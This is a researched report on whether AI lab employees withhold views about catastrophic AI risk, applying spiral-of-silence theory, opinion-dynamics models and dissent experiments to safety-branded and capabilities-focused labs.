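# Which views go unspoken in safety-branded and capabilities-focused AI labs

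## The question, the terms and what would count as evidence

A handful of companies, usually called labs, build the most powerful AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their employees think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, while others think this is unlikely or easy enough to avoid. Governments, journalists and the public learn about these opinions mostly from what employees choose to say, so it matters which ones they keep to themselves.

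An engineer who fears a catastrophe and works at a company that prizes speed has obvious reasons to keep quiet, because her colleagues are excited about the next release and few of them want to hear that it should not exist. An engineer who thinks the danger is overblown may keep quiet for much the same reason if he works at a company founded out of concern about that danger. Most writing about silence in AI companies concerns people like her. It is much less clear whether there are many people like him, and whether they are silent.

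### Two positions

On what might be called the hidden-concern position, the views that go unspoken at AI developers are mainly worries about safety. Its best-known statement is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The signatories argue that the companies know things about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Whistleblower law offers little help, because it protects reports of illegal acts and many of the risks in question don't yet involve any. Some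 signatories also feared retaliation. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* presents a more social version of the same position, one that doesn't involve contracts. The essay urges worried people, especially those in AI policy, to speak up without shame. Its author argues that listeners notice embarrassment, and that someone who talks about the danger as if the belief were shameful teaches others to treat it that way. The author also thinks worried people have more support than their manner suggests, since Nobel laureates and heads of labs say there is a real problem.

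The alternative is the local-majority position, which holds that people keep quiet about whichever opinion they think is outnumbered where they are. That would be concern about AI risk in one company and doubt about it in another. Few people have argued this about labs directly. The nearest statements come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a large share of its effort into AI safety. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, wrote on the movement's online forum that he had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He worried that he would think quite differently if he had ended up among other people. Barnett complains in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that many circles in the movement now treat slowing AI down as part of its identity, and reports that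 a prominent member publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI startup.

These two accounts support the weaker claim that doubt about AI risk can bring social disapproval from people who care about AI risk, but neither is evidence of silence at a lab. MacAskill was describing a movement, and he did so publicly. Barnett's critic attacked him for starting a company, not for expressing an opinion, and Barnett went on to publish his views at length.

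The penalty for doubting the danger may not carry over to a company. A movement rewards its members largely with esteem, whereas even a company founded out of worry earns its money by selling AI systems. Its sales staff and some investors may be pleased to hear an engineer say the danger is small. But many of the engineer's colleagues may have joined to reduce the risk. MacAskill describes how such people, if they think the end of the world is imminent, can come to see anyone who disagrees as useless at best, and at worst harmful for spreading misinformation. Which pressure is stronger in a given company is an empirical question.

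The two positions also make the same prediction in many cases. Both imply that worried staff keep quiet at a company where most of their colleagues want to press on. An account of a frightened employee who says nothing at a company built around speed, however vivid, is therefore not evidence for one position over the other. Their predictions differ only where worry is the prevailing view, so the deciding evidence has to come from workplaces where most staff are worried, or believe that most are.

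### The ideas behind the local-majority position

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann named the **spiral of silence**. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* recounts that she began with a puzzle from the 1965 West German election, in which the two main parties were level in voting intention while expectations about who would win swung sharply. In two 1974 articles and a 1984 book, she argued that people watch which opinions are gaining ground and fear isolation, so those who think they are outnumbered speak less. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which discourages still more of them from speaking. A few people, whom she called the hard core, keep talking regardless. AURA Lab gives the example of employees who doubt a workplace initiative, sense that they are outnumbered and nod along, each taking the others' silence for agreement. The initiative then appears to have unanimous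 support, although a substantial share of the staff has reservations.

The process depends on the **perceived majority**, the view that members of a group believe most others hold, whether or not most do. An employee infers her colleagues' opinions from what people say in meetings, the chief executive's essays and what gets praised in the company chat, all of which overrepresent confident and senior people. Two people at neighbouring desks can perceive different majorities, and the theory predicts that they will then behave differently even if their own opinions are identical.

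The majority that matters to a speaker is the one in her **reference group**, the set of people whose approval she cares about. This may be a team of eight or a professional community that stretches across several employers, rather than the whole company. An engineer on a product team at a company that publishes essays about extinction may have teammates who dismiss the subject, and he will then find doubt easy to voice and concern awkward. A safety researcher at a company that prizes speed may take her cues from friends at other labs who share her fears. A firm of several thousand people, many of them recent hires, probably has multiple local majorities, so anyone who claims that "the company" silences an opinion needs to specify where in the company this happens.

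**Pluralistic ignorance** is a state in which most members of a group privately differ from what each takes to be the group's view. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a well-known case among American students, who on average believed that their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. Unlike the spiral of silence, which can silence people who correctly believe they are in the minority, pluralistic ignorance requires most members to believe wrongly that few others share their view. MacAskill comes close to alleging it when he writes that core researchers are often "much more uncertain and pluralist" than "the vibe" suggests. That is one well-placed man's impression, however, and being uncertain about a catastrophe is not the same as thinking it improbable.

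### Four opinions that can go unspoken

Discussions of silence at AI labs tend to conflate four views. Risk concern is the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Risk scepticism is the view that such a catastrophe is unlikely or easily avoided, whether because the technical problems will be solved or because the whole subject is science fiction. Employer criticism is the view that one's own company is acting wrongly or recklessly. The stop view is that nobody, including one's own employer, should now be building more powerful systems.

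Concern about AI and criticism of one's employer don't always go together. A person can be very worried about AI but not criticise her employer, because she thinks it is the most careful firm in a dangerous race. A sceptic about the danger can be a harsh critic of his company if he believes it exaggerates the danger to look important.

In 2024, OpenAI tolerated warnings about AI but discouraged criticism of the company. The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that AI companies had themselves acknowledged serious risks from the technology, so an OpenAI employee who said that AI might go catastrophically wrong was repeating what the industry's leaders had already said. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, however, he declined to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the whistleblower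 support organisation AIWI, this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. (Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms into some severance agreements, and stopped after the outcry over OpenAI's.) The letter is often cited as proof that labs suppress worry about AI, but it is better evidence that they suppress criticism of themselves, since its first demand is an end to agreements that forbid criticising the company over risk.

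The stop view can be harder to voice than concern, even at a lab where staff talk about extinction over lunch. An employee who shares their concern and concludes that everyone should stop work is telling her colleagues that their jobs should not exist. Staff could voice fear freely and still leave the stop view unspoken, and an observer who counted only expressions of worry would miss this.

### Why the two labels are contested

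In this report, a safety-branded lab is a developer that presents reducing AI risk as its reason to exist. A capabilities-focused lab is one whose public identity rests mainly on building and releasing powerful systems. Anthropic is the standard example of the first, and people often put OpenAI, Meta and xAI in the second group.

Both classifications are open to dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require, and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the stated aim of benefiting humanity. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious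 rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. It would be hard to tell the two companies apart by their founding documents.

So the labels describe a company's public identity, not its conduct. They are also only a rough proxy for what employees believe their colleagues think, which is what matters here. A company's reputation affects that belief because it affects who applies and what new employees expect to find. But the belief can also change when the company changes course. A worried Anthropic employee who took the pause pledge as a sign of what her colleagues thought may have revised her guess after February 2026. Accounts from 2023 or 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to the present climate.

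### What evidence would have to show

Silence alone doesn't show that people are withholding an opinion, since they may agree with what has been said or have no view. Showing that an opinion goes unspoken requires measuring three things in the same group: what people think privately, what they believe most of the others think, and what they say. An anonymous survey can measure private opinions if it lets people answer that they have no view, since many employees at any large firm see their work as just a job. A separate question is needed to measure what they believe the majority thinks, such as what share of their colleagues they think would call a catastrophe likely. Evidence of what people say has to come from meetings, internal messages or public statements, or, as a second-best source, from their own reports.

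Most people say very little about most things, so a low rate of speech among sceptics counts as evidence only if non-sceptics speak more. The figures below describe risk scepticism at an imaginary lab where 30% of non-sceptics talk openly about their views on AI risk.

| Staff who are privately sceptical | Colleagues' average guess | Sceptics who say so | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 5% | Silence, with pluralistic ignorance |
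| 4% | 5% | 3% | A real minority that keeps quiet |
| 4% | 5% | 30% | A rare view, freely spoken |
| 60% | 60% | 5% | Silence with some cause other than feeling outnumbered |

In all four cases, no more than 3% of the staff voice any scepticism, so a visitor would hear very little of it and might well draw the same conclusion each time. Even the first pattern would not be enough to show a spiral. That would require evidence that sceptics who feel outnumbered speak less than those who do not, and ideally that the gap widens over time. "What they say" also needs care, because people soften their opinions as well as withhold them. Someone who privately thinks the danger is negligible may tell others that it is hard to know and worth taking seriously, and a crude count would record him as concerned.

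A view can seem absent from a lab for several other reasons. The simplest is selection, meaning that people who hold the view never joined or have left. A lab that advertises its fear of AI will presumably attract few applicants who find that fear silly, leaving nobody to silence. Only measuring private opinion can settle this, so testimony about what "nobody here says" is weak evidence on its own.

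Contracts and confidentiality are a second possible reason that views go unspoken, and their effects differ from those of social pressure. A non-disparagement clause restrains critics of the company however many colleagues agree with them. Confidentiality restrains anyone who wants to cite secret facts, whether or not they are worried about the risk. Neither does much to stop an engineer from telling his own team that he thinks the risk is small. So if an opinion is missing from conversations between colleagues as well as from public debate, contracts are probably not the reason. They are a more likely explanation when people start talking as soon as a company releases them from an agreement.

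People may also stay quiet because they expect speaking to achieve nothing. This is easy to confuse with fear of disapproval, since believing that nobody agrees can lead to both. An anonymous channel helps to separate them because it removes most of the social risk of speaking but not the sense of futility. Employees who ignore such a channel are therefore more likely resigned than afraid, but only if they trust it. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process, which suggests that trust was low.

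Finally, an employee may argue a point every week inside the company and never in public. The signatories described something like this when they wrote that their agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. A spiral of silence within a lab would keep people quiet among colleagues, whereas this employee is quiet only in public. Open letters and resignation posts record speech to the public, so their absence from a given company is weak evidence of what its staff tell each other.

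## What spiral of silence theory predicts for a lab with a strong majority view

Noelle-Neumann, a pollster and professor, traced the puzzle of the 1965 election to the opinion climate, people's sense of which side was gaining. Em Griffin's textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory* describes the 1980 American presidential race the same way. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan were about even in the polls for two months, while each week more people expected Reagan to win. A late swing then gave him a landslide.

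### From fear of isolation to a changed climate

Noelle-Neumann's explanation starts from the fear of isolation. She relied heavily on the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the others in the room were working for Asch and all gave the same wrong answer. Most participants went along with them at least some of the time.

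Noelle-Neumann believed that people who fear isolation constantly track what others think, and do so rather accurately, using what she called a quasi-statistical sense. She recommended measuring it by asking people whether most others hold a view and whether more or fewer will hold it a year from now. Griffin reports that when the two answers conflict, willingness to speak depends more on the forecast. A person who thinks her side is shrinking may therefore go quiet while it is still the larger one.

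People then choose whether to speak or stay silent, a choice Noelle-Neumann measured with the train test. Her interviewers asked people to imagine a five-hour train journey on which the passenger beside them brings up a subject such as abortion, and asked whether they would like to talk to that person. She chose a train because the setting is public, anonymous and familiar to most people. Critics object that answers about a hypothetical conversation may be a poor guide to behavior in real ones.

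Finally, these choices change the climate that everyone is watching, so some people who were still speaking now see themselves as outnumbered and stop.

Noelle-Neumann expected a spiral of silence only under three conditions, which Donsbach lists in *The challenge of the spiral-of-silence theory*. Opinion on the subject must be changing, the mass media must take an identifiable position, and the dispute must have a moral side, so that people who hold the wrong view seem bad as well as mistaken. The moral condition rules out many arguments at an AI lab. Two engineers can usually disagree about whether a training method will work without either of them looking like a bad person. Doubt about catastrophic risk meets the condition only where colleagues treat it as a moral failing, such as indifference to people's lives, and worry meets it only where colleagues think a worried person is disloyal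 or is holding back cures for disease.

The media condition fits a company less well. Noelle-Neumann wrote that she had never found a spiral of silence that went against the tenor of the media, but employees also learn what their colleagues think from internal channels, where most people may favor the opposite view. Donsbach, who worked with her at the University of Mainz, argues that fear of isolation is the essential part of the theory and that the media belong in it only because of how modern western democracies work.

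Fear of isolation may not be what keeps people silent. Griffin notes that Noelle-Neumann's surveys seldom checked whether silent people feared isolation more than talkative ones did, and that people may also keep quiet because they are shy, uninterested or polite. Employees have another reason, since voicing an unpopular opinion might lose them a promotion. Fear for one's career and fear of isolation usually lead to the same behaviour, but when a manager disagrees with most of her team, an employee who fears isolation will avoid contradicting the team, while one who fears for his career will avoid contradicting the manager.

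### Why either opinion can lose

None of these steps depends on what the opinion is. The theory requires only that people moralise about the subject and believe one side is ahead, and they can be wrong about which side that is. Noelle-Neumann and Thomas Petersen wrote that an opinion can dominate in public even if most of the population holds the opposing view.

She also found the process in very different settings. One of her favourite examples was Alexis de Tocqueville's account of religion in France before the Revolution. People who still held the old faith were afraid of being the only ones, so they joined the crowd that seemed to have abandoned it. The view that went unspoken was the traditional one, which the Church supported.

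A minority that appears to be winning can be more willing to talk than the majority. Donsbach describes a survey in North Carolina about a proposed constitutional amendment to ban abortion. Supporters were a minority at the time, but they were far more inclined than opponents to think that most people agreed with them. They were also more willing to talk.

The theory therefore fits the local-majority position, since it gives no reason to expect worry to be the silent opinion at every lab.

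### The hard core and the avant-garde

Noelle-Neumann described two kinds of people who keep talking however badly outnumbered they are. The hard core are people whom the majority has already defeated and put entirely on the defensive. They are already isolated, so speaking out isolates them little further. Her example was Don Quixote, who stays loyal to a code of chivalry that disappeared two centuries earlier, though everyone laughs at him. The avant-garde are intellectuals, artists and reformers who believe they are ahead of their time. Isolation still hurts them, but they can bear it because they expect others to agree eventually. They also want a public response, even though it is usually hostile.

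Both the hard core and the avant-garde could exist in either type of lab. An engineer at a safety-branded lab belongs to the hard core if he has called the danger science fiction for years and his colleagues long ago stopped arguing with him. A researcher at a capabilities-focused lab belongs to the avant-garde if she warns of catastrophe because she expects events to prove her right. A sceptic who expects the predicted disasters not to happen could also belong to the avant-garde.

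People who keep voicing a minority view stop a spiral from reaching complete silence, and they give others something to rally to if the climate of opinion shifts. Noelle-Neumann thought that only people who do not fear isolation can change public opinion. But listeners may judge an opinion by the few people who still voice it. If the only sceptics anyone hears at a lab are contemptuous, a colleague with milder doubts may keep quiet to avoid being taken for one of them.

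An obvious objection is that these categories make the theory impossible to refute, since silence from an outnumbered person confirms it and anyone who speaks up can be classed as hard core. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici, who studied how determined minorities change majorities, called the categories a "finagle factor" that Noelle-Neumann had added to cover the cases her theory missed. Griffin reads them more charitably, as limits on where the theory applies. That reading helps only if researchers can identify the hard core by something other than their speaking up.

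Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer (2010), in *A Spiral of Silence for Some*, proposed using attitude certainty, meaning how sure people are of their opinion. In three surveys, they found that the opinion climate predicted whether people spoke up if their certainty was low or moderate, but not if it was high. This answers the objection well, because a researcher can measure certainty first and then check who speaks. It also narrows the theory to people who are less certain. Many people at AI labs have thought about catastrophic risk for years and are presumably sure of their conclusions, whatever those are. The people most likely to go quiet are those with half-formed views, such as a new employee at a safety-branded lab who finds the case for catastrophe less convincing than she expected and isn't certain why.

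### A lab of 100 people

In a hypothetical lab of 100 employees, 60 are concerned about catastrophic risk and 40 are unworried. The concerned employees all speak up as long as they seem to be the majority. Five of the unworried always speak up. Each of the other 35 does so only if their side's apparent support reaches a certain level, which is 31% for the first person, 32% for the next, and so on up to 65%.

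At the start, everyone knows that 40% of employees are unworried. Five of the unworried always speak, and ten others each need somewhere between 31% and 40% of employees to share their view before they speak, so 15 speak in total. Anyone who judges opinion by what she hears now counts 15 unworried voices among 75, or 20%. That is less than any of the ten need, so they stop speaking.

| Round | Apparent share of unworried staff | Unworried staff who speak | Concerned staff who speak |
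|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15 | 60 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 | 60 |
| 3 and after | 8% | 5 | 60 |

Nobody has changed their mind or began with a false belief. If 60 people are instead unworried and 40 are concerned, every number stays the same, and concern appears to have 8% support.

An anonymous poll would not help this lab for long. If management published the true figure of 40%, the same ten people would speak up, notice how few others had joined them, and go quiet again. Many of the unworried would speak up only if their side had more support than it really has.

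In another lab, 55 of the 100 employees are unworried. But the company is famous for its fear of AI, and everyone assumes that 80% of the staff are concerned. Five of the unworried always speak, and the other 50 speak only if they think at least 30% of the staff agree with them. They think only 20% do, so they say nothing. The 45 concerned employees all speak, so only five of the 50 people speaking are unworried. The majority now looks like 10% of the company, which seems to confirm what everyone assumed. This is pluralistic ignorance, and in this case a poll would work. Once the unworried learned that they made up 55% of the staff, all of them would speak, and hearing one another would keep them talking.

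The example assumes that everyone sees the same climate, but critics of Noelle-Neumann argue that people project their own opinions onto others. If unworried employees overestimate how many colleagues agree with them, fewer will fall silent. Noelle-Neumann replied that when the climate changes, supporters of different parties see it move in the same direction, which suggests that projection doesn't fully explain what they perceive. The example also assumes that everyone hears everyone else, which is clearly false at a company of several thousand people.

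### Who talks to whom

Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019), in *The dynamics of opinion expression*, built a mathematical model in which people hear some colleagues more than others. Two groups hold fixed, opposing opinions, and each person either speaks or stays silent. A person speaks if voiced agreement among her contacts exceeds voiced disagreement by more than a threshold, *c*, which could stand for the effort or risk of speaking. Agreement and disagreement are measured as shares of all her contacts, and silent contacts count for neither side.

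The important quantity is how much contact the members of a group have with their own side compared with the other. For a group of *N*₁ people facing *N*₂ opponents, it is

γ = ((*N*₁ − 1) / *N*₂) × (*q*₁₁ / *q*₁₂)

where *q*₁₁ is the strength of the tie between two members of the group and *q*₁₂ is the strength of a tie across the divide. If both groups are speaking, members of this one are willing to continue only if (γ − 1)/(γ + 1) is greater than *c*, which means that γ must be above (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*). If their opponents are silent, γ need only be above *c*/(1 − *c*). With a cost of 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.22 and 0.11.

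Suppose a lab has 70 concerned and 30 unworried employees. If everyone has equally strong ties to everyone else, γ is 2.3 for the concerned and about 0.41 for the unworried, so the unworried cannot keep talking while the concerned do. If the unworried instead work mostly together, and their ties to each other are five times as strong as their ties to the concerned, their γ rises to about 2.07. They can then keep talking in public, although they are still only 30% of the staff.

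A minority can silence a majority. Suppose the same 30 people also run the teams, and the concerned are scattered across those teams, so that ties among the concerned are only half as strong as their ties to the unworried. The γ of the concerned falls to 1.15, just below the threshold, so they cannot keep talking while the unworried do. In the model, at most one side can then speak, and which side depends on where the two started. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) explains that members of a silenced majority learn that their opinion is rarely supported and often challenged, so each is better off saying nothing.

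Close ties alone cannot always keep a small group speaking. In one case Gaisbauer and colleagues analysed, where people had a 0.2 probability of a connection to someone on the other side, both sides could speak only if the minority made up at least 22% of the population. A handful of sceptics at a safety-branded lab would therefore also need a low enough cost of speaking. The model represents the hard core as people whose cost is negative because they feel an urge to speak.

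People in the model also learn from experience. Each speaker addresses a random contact, becoming more willing to speak after agreement and less willing after disagreement. With the cost parameter set to 0.1 and well-connected opponents, a group with γ below about 0.5 always ended up mostly silent, while a group with γ above about 4.2 could not be silenced. Between these values, the outcome could depend on the starting point. The process needed no mass media, which makes the theory easier to apply inside a company than Noelle-Neumann's own conditions suggest.

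The model is a simplification. It treats everyone in a group as interchangeable, whereas a real company has a few people whom everybody hears. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025) applies the same rules to more realistic networks, in which people befriend their friends' friends and seek out those who agree with them. The original model also leaves out turnover, which is constant at AI companies. *Opinion formation in an open system and the spiral of silence* (Gawroński, Nawojczyk and Kułakowski, 2014) simulates a group that people join and leave, run twice with a leader who holds a different opinion each time. The difference in what members said lasted long after the leader had gone. If that holds for real companies, a founder's views could shape what staff say years later, even among people who never met the founder.

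### Which climate an employee watches

An employee is exposed to several climates of opinion at once, including those of her team, company, profession and country. Noelle-Neumann thought the judgement of anonymous strangers mattered most. Her critics think family, friends and other reference groups matter more, and they are probably right about workplaces, where an employee can face her teammates' disapproval for years.

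*Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks* (Eilders, Gerads and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 66 studies in which people who felt outnumbered held back more in front of those close to them than in front of strangers. The paper classes coworkers as a secondary group, less close than family and friends but still a group whose opinion people can perceive. More distant contacts may disagree with a speaker more often, but the speaker has less to lose from any one of them.

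Donsbach defends Noelle-Neumann by pointing out that reference groups follow the media too, so apparent pressure from friends may indirectly reflect the national climate of opinion. He also reports a survey by the communication researcher Carroll Glynn, who asked residents of Madison, Wisconsin, what their neighbours thought and what the city as a whole thought. The two answers differed on four of six topics. People can evidently tell a local climate of opinion from a wider one, although Glynn did not test which affected what people said.

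Which climate of opinion matters probably depends on who is listening. In a team meeting, an employee will mostly consider her team. On a company-wide channel, she has to consider thousands of colleagues, most of whom she knows only by the company's reputation, so mistaken beliefs about the majority should have the most effect there. If she posts under her own name on a public website, her audience includes strangers, colleagues and people at other labs who might hire her. The national climate is likely to matter least, except when she posts publicly. An opinion can therefore be common in team meetings and absent from the company channel, or the reverse.

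### Predictions for each opinion

The table assumes that staff believe most of their colleagues share the outlook their company is known for. Where a team's majority view differs from the company's, the theory predicts that members will go by the team's view when deciding what to say to each other.

| Opinion | Safety-branded lab | Capabilities-focused lab |
|---|---|---|
| Risk concern | Staff voice it freely | Staff hold it back |
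| Risk scepticism | Staff hold it back | Staff voice it freely |
| Employer criticism | Depends on whether staff think their colleagues trust the company | Depends on whether staff think their colleagues trust the company |
| Stop view | Staff hold it back, even from worried colleagues | Staff hold it back, probably more than concern |

The two entries for risk at a safety-branded lab distinguish the local-majority position from the hidden-concern position. If the local-majority position is right, sceptics there should speak up less than worried colleagues who are equally certain. The gap should be widest among people who are unsure of their opinion, and it should shrink or reverse on teams where sceptics believe they are the majority. If worried staff are quieter even where they believe most colleagues share their worry, either the local-majority position is wrong about that lab or something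 stronger than fear of isolation is keeping them quiet.

Criticism of the employer depends on a different majority view, the one about the company itself. An employee who accuses a safety-branded lab of betraying its mission appeals to a value her colleagues share, but she will still feel outnumbered if she thinks they regard the lab as the most careful one available. An employee who accuses the same lab of exaggerating the danger has neither a shared value to appeal to nor a majority on her side. At a capabilities-focused lab, it should be easier to complain that the company moves too slowly than that it is reckless. At both kinds of lab, criticism should increase after a decision that visibly upsets many people, because each critic then learns that others agree with her.

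People who want nobody to build more powerful systems seldom take jobs building them, so holders of the stop view are probably outnumbered at every lab. The theory therefore predicts that they will be quiet at both kinds of lab, but it is less clear how colleagues at a safety-branded lab would treat one who spoke. She would be a pro-norm dissenter, someone more extreme than the average member in the direction the group is thought to lean, and psychologists have tested whether groups are gentler with such people than with dissenters on the other side. If worried colleagues see her as an especially committed member of their own camp, she may find it easier to voice her view there than a sceptic would to voice his doubts. But she may find it harder if they think she is accusing them of doing harm by coming to work.

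## Experiments and public surveys on who speaks when outnumbered

Some of the clearest evidence on pro-norm dissenters comes from research on Stanford students' views on alcohol. Stanford banned drinking in the common areas of first-year dormitories, but people generally assumed that students were keen on alcohol. In *Expressing Deviant Opinions*, Miller and Morrison (2009) asked whether students with extreme pro-alcohol views talked more than students with extreme anti-alcohol views.

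Ohio State University's press release *Extremists More Willing To Share Their Opinions, Study Finds* describes Miller and Morrison's research. In the first study, 37 students rated the dormitory policy on a scale from 1 (very strongly opposed) to 9 (very strongly in favour). The average answer was near the middle, but most students thought the typical Stanford student was more pro-alcohol than they were. In later studies, students also rated how willing they would be to discuss alcohol with other students. The most pro-alcohol students were generally the most willing, and they tended to think their opinion was much more popular than it was. In Miller and Morrison's analysis, that mistake explained only part of the difference in willingness to talk, so there was probably another cause.

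To test whether the mistaken belief affected willingness to speak, the researchers gave students false data indicating that their peers held fairly conservative, anti-alcohol views. Strongly pro-alcohol students who saw the data became less willing to talk, as the theory predicts. But strongly anti-alcohol students did not become more willing, even though the data indicated that most students agreed with them. Morrison suggested that their sense of being outnumbered might be too entrenched for one experiment to change. She also thought they might feel less comfortable speaking because they had less practice at it.

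A staff poll might therefore not end a spiral of silence. In the earlier example, 55 of a lab's 100 employees were unworried and kept quiet about it, and publishing the true figure got them all talking. The Stanford results suggest that a poll could instead quiet the most worried employees while the unworried ones still say nothing.

A single set of figures from an experimenter is a weak treatment, though. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance*, had some first-year students discuss how students misjudge each other's views on drinking, while others discussed how individuals make decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second. Correcting a false belief about peers can evidently have lasting effects, but they measured drinking, not whether students spoke more openly.

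### Two kinds of vocal minority

The pro-alcohol students were a vocal minority, but they differed from Noelle-Neumann's hard core, who speak even though they know they are outnumbered. Pro-norm dissenters often speak because they think most people agree with them. Morrison and Miller had written about silent and vocal minorities in a 2008 paper subtitled "Not All Deviants Feel Marginal". A later review article, *Minority Opinions*, describes people as especially likely to voice a minority opinion if they have strong attitudes or if they differ from the majority in the direction their group considers desirable.

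A pro-norm dissenter and a hard-core sceptic would probably sound quite different at a safety-branded lab. The dissenter might remark in a meeting that of course everyone here expects a catastrophe within ten years, when most people there think it unlikely but worth preventing. She would be surprised to be asked for an argument. The sceptic would start by conceding that nobody agrees with him, and would have arguments ready because he has had to defend his opinion before.

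At a capabilities-focused lab, the pro-norm dissenter might be an engineer who jokes that safety reviews exist to slow everyone down and expects the whole team to laugh. Some teammates may privately be glad of the reviews. The hard core would include a researcher who keeps sending memos about catastrophic risk even though her managers have ignored all the earlier ones.

Someone studying a lab could tell the two kinds of speaker apart by asking each what share of colleagues agree. The pro-norm dissenter's guess should be far too high, and the hard-core member's should be low and roughly right. A credible poll might embarrass the first into silence, but the second would learn nothing new from it. An employee with the stop view resembles the pro-alcohol students if she thinks her worried colleagues secretly agree that everyone should stop work, and belongs to the hard core if she knows that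 they don't.

The distinction also affects what everyone else hears. Ohio State University reports that Morrison described a cycle in which people regularly hear extreme versions of their group's opinion and come to believe that the group is more extreme than it is. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) found in six experiments that people thought an opinion was more widespread after hearing one group member repeat it, even when they knew that only one person was speaking.

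At a safety-branded lab, a few people who post about extinction every day could therefore make a moderately worried employee feel like a sceptic. She might then not say that she puts the risk at 3%, even though many of her colleagues would give a similar figure. In that case, moderate concern would go unspoken, and anyone looking only for worried and unworried camps could easily miss it. Moderates at a capabilities-focused lab could go quiet in the same way if a few loud colleagues dismissed every safety measure.

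### How groups treat dissenters

In *Pro-norm and Anti-norm Deviance Within and Between Groups* (2000), Abrams, Marques and colleagues found that people were harsher on fellow group members who went against the group's norm than on those who went beyond it. Pro-norm dissenters therefore seem to have less to fear than sceptics, even though both stray from the average opinion.

The penalty for going against a norm also depends on the dissenter's standing in the group. In *Membership role and subjective group dynamics* (2016), Pinto, Marques and colleagues told students at Portuguese universities about two fictitious students. One took the popular position that students should unite to negotiate over a reform of European universities. The other said students were too immature to take part in such decisions and should obey the authorities. The researchers varied whether each was a "full" member,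 who felt at home at the university and wanted to stay, or a "marginal" one, who did not fit in and wanted to leave. Participants rated both on scales such as selfish to altruistic and disloyal to loyal.

Participants were hardest on the dissenter when he and the person defending the popular view were both full members of the participants' own university. They were easiest on him, and most inclined to support his position, when he was a full member and the defender was marginal. In earlier experiments that Pinto and colleagues summarise, people were especially hard on dissenters from their own group who were full members, but not on those who were new or marginal.

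An established engineer who calls catastrophic risk science fiction may therefore get a worse reception at a safety-branded lab than a new employee who says the same. But the experiments were small (51 students in the first and 113 in the second), and the dissenting opinion insulted the group. Such an insult is closer to telling colleagues that they are unfit to judge AI risk than to telling them that the risk is low, and they may forgive the claim about low risk much more easily.

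People who criticise a dissenter may not believe what they say. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports two experiments on this, one using a wine tasting and the other the evaluation of an academic text. Participants who had gone along with the group's judgement under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had not. In a third study, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic was sincere. Similarly, a privately doubtful employee at a safety-branded lab might attack a sceptic to prove her own commitment, and a privately frightened one at a capabilities-focused lab might mock a colleague's fears. Either would make the majority look more solid.

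People also expect more punishment for dissent than they get. PsyPost's *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* describes studies in which some participants predicted how others would react to their political dissent, and the others reported how they did react. About eight in ten predictors overestimated the rejection they would face. On average, predicted rejection exceeded actual rejection by close to one standard deviation (*d* = 0.87). Sceptics at a lab might therefore stay silent even if its managers sincerely welcome disagreement.

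Some people dissent because they care about the group. Packer (2008), in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, distinguishes members who challenge a norm to change it from those who ignore it because they have lost interest in the group. He predicts that strongly attached members will challenge a norm when they think it harms the group. If he is right, a lab's harshest internal critics may include some of the people most devoted to its mission.

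### How large the effect is among the public

Surveys usually find that people who feel outnumbered speak only slightly less. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan combined 17 studies in 1997 and found a very weak but statistically significant correlation of about .05 between perceived support for people's opinions and their willingness to voice them. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined the 66 studies mentioned earlier, with more than 27,000 participants, and found a correlation of .10.

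A correlation of .10 is small. If half the people in a group feel outnumbered and half the group speaks up, it means that 45% of those who feel outnumbered speak, compared with 55% of the rest. A theory that explains this gap of ten percentage points is useful, but it leaves most silence unexplained.

The effect was much stronger, and the largest in the analysis, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, meaning ones that affect their own lives. The correlation there was .34, or 33% against 67% in the same example. AI risk is an obtrusive issue for people who build AI systems, but coworkers are not quite family, friends or neighbours, so .34 may not apply to them.

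Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski also found that the effect was no weaker online and did not depend on how many people were listening. The theory's critics might have expected audience size to matter, since a larger audience includes more people to offend.

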